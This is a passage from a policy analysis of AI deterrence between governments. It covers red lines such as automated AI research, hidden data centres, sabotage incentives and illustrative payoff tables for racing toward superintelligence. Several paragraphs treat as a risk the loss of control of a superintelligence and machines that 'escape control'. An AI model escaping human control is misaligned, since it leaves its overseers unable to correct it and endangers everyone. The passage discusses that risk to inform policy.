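Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks a red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, which is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a red line can be useful without being exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a red line for AI, which is systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement.

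That line may come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies as a key assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier lines if progress proved faster. A limit on training computation would be one such earlier line. It would also be far more precise, because inspectors can measure computation, whereas a government could dispute for months whether humans were still directing its research.

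Hidden sites also make a ban harder to enforce. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. This is true of the largest, but satellites may miss a site with fewer than 10,000 H100s. Sabotage could deter a training run that needs a huge data centre for months, but it could not deter one that a small building can finish in a few weeks.

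*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr for the research organisation RAND, questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter at all. A government loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If, to use invented numbers, success is worth 100 and a sabotaged project wastes 20, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds one in six. The saboteurs would then have to stop more than five projects in six, and an even larger share if the prize looked bigger.

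Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some government might race anyway, but say the threat would still slow it by making it spend money on defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence because it slows both sides, but warns that if such defences made projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

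Rehman and his colleagues also feared attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create this risk. They are partly right, since governments would spy on and fear each other even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a declared policy of attacking visible projects gives a government one more reason to hide its own. Inspection would make mistaken attacks less likely, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to push rivals towards inspection.

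### Answering a run with a run

The simplest threat, which needs no sabotage, is to resume training if the other side does. To see when this would work, suppose that winning a race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, losing the race is worth −100, and losing control of the superintelligence is worth −1,000 to everyone. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows a government's expected result under two beliefs about the chance of losing control. For simplicity, that chance is the same whether one side races or both do. All the numbers are invented.

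| | It thinks the chance is 2% | It thinks the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 78 | −120 |
| Its rival races alone | −118 | −280 |
| Both race | −20 | −200 |

A government in the first column wants to race alone, because it can then expect 78. If its rival would notice quickly and join in, it can expect only −20 and does better by holding back. The rival's threat to resume training can therefore restrain even a government that is not very worried, provided the rival detects the run before it produces a decisive lead.

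If a government carries out its threat to answer training with training, both sides end up with a more dangerous model that they can keep and copy. Retaliation with gas is easier to reverse, because both armies can stop later and the gas disperses. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

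The threat to resume training also requires each side to keep enough chips to do so quickly, just as gas deterrence required stocks of gas, and those chips shorten both sides' breakout time. It would be safer to retaliate by means other than training. The injured side could stop supplying chips to the violator, refuse it licences or suspend its access to shared data centres, and lift these measures when the violator's training run ended.

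### Whether shared fear is enough

In the table's second column, a government expects −120 from winning the race by itself and 0 from not pursuing the technology, so it would keep the ban even without a penalty for breaking it, as long as its rival did too. MIRI likewise argues that nobody gains from building superhuman machines that then escape control. Scher and colleagues accordingly call the incentive to cheat illusory. With the table's numbers, racing alone has a negative expected payoff once the chance of losing control exceeds about 9%.

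But even a frightened government would rather race than let its rival race alone, since −200 is better than −280. Fear makes restraint stable only if each side is confident that the other is holding back, so inspection would still matter. If its rival were already racing, a government would do better to stay out only if joining would greatly increase the danger, raising the chance of disaster from 20% to more than 28%.

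The behaviour of AI companies suggests that fear of a catastrophe is not enough on its own to stop development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, yet his company builds frontier models. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. Governments might behave differently because, unlike companies, they can sign a treaty that binds foreign competitors. But they would face the same temptation to keep racing whenever they doubted each other's compliance.

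Governments also disagree about the danger. If one government puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2% and another puts it at 20%, the first has a reason to cheat, and the second, knowing this, has a reason to prepare. Trump's wish to leave the technology as it is does not suggest that he shares the fear the argument depends on. An alarming accident could change these views, but governments might draw different lessons from it.

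Governments may also disagree about what the winner of the AI race would gain. An essay in Lawfare, which calls the race misguided, says those in it believe that the winner will "rule the world", a belief that makes a large risk look acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* quotes Schmidt's warning that a state that rushes and loses control of its AI endangers every other state. But a government that accepts this may decide to be more careful than its rival rather than to stop.

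Two proposals from RAND would reduce the value of winning the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and they propose making the AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. If such measures cut the value of winning from 100 to 20, even a 2% chance of losing control would make racing alone a losing bet. But Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate its rivals completely, even those with nuclear weapons. If they are right, resilience would not reduce the value of winning by much.
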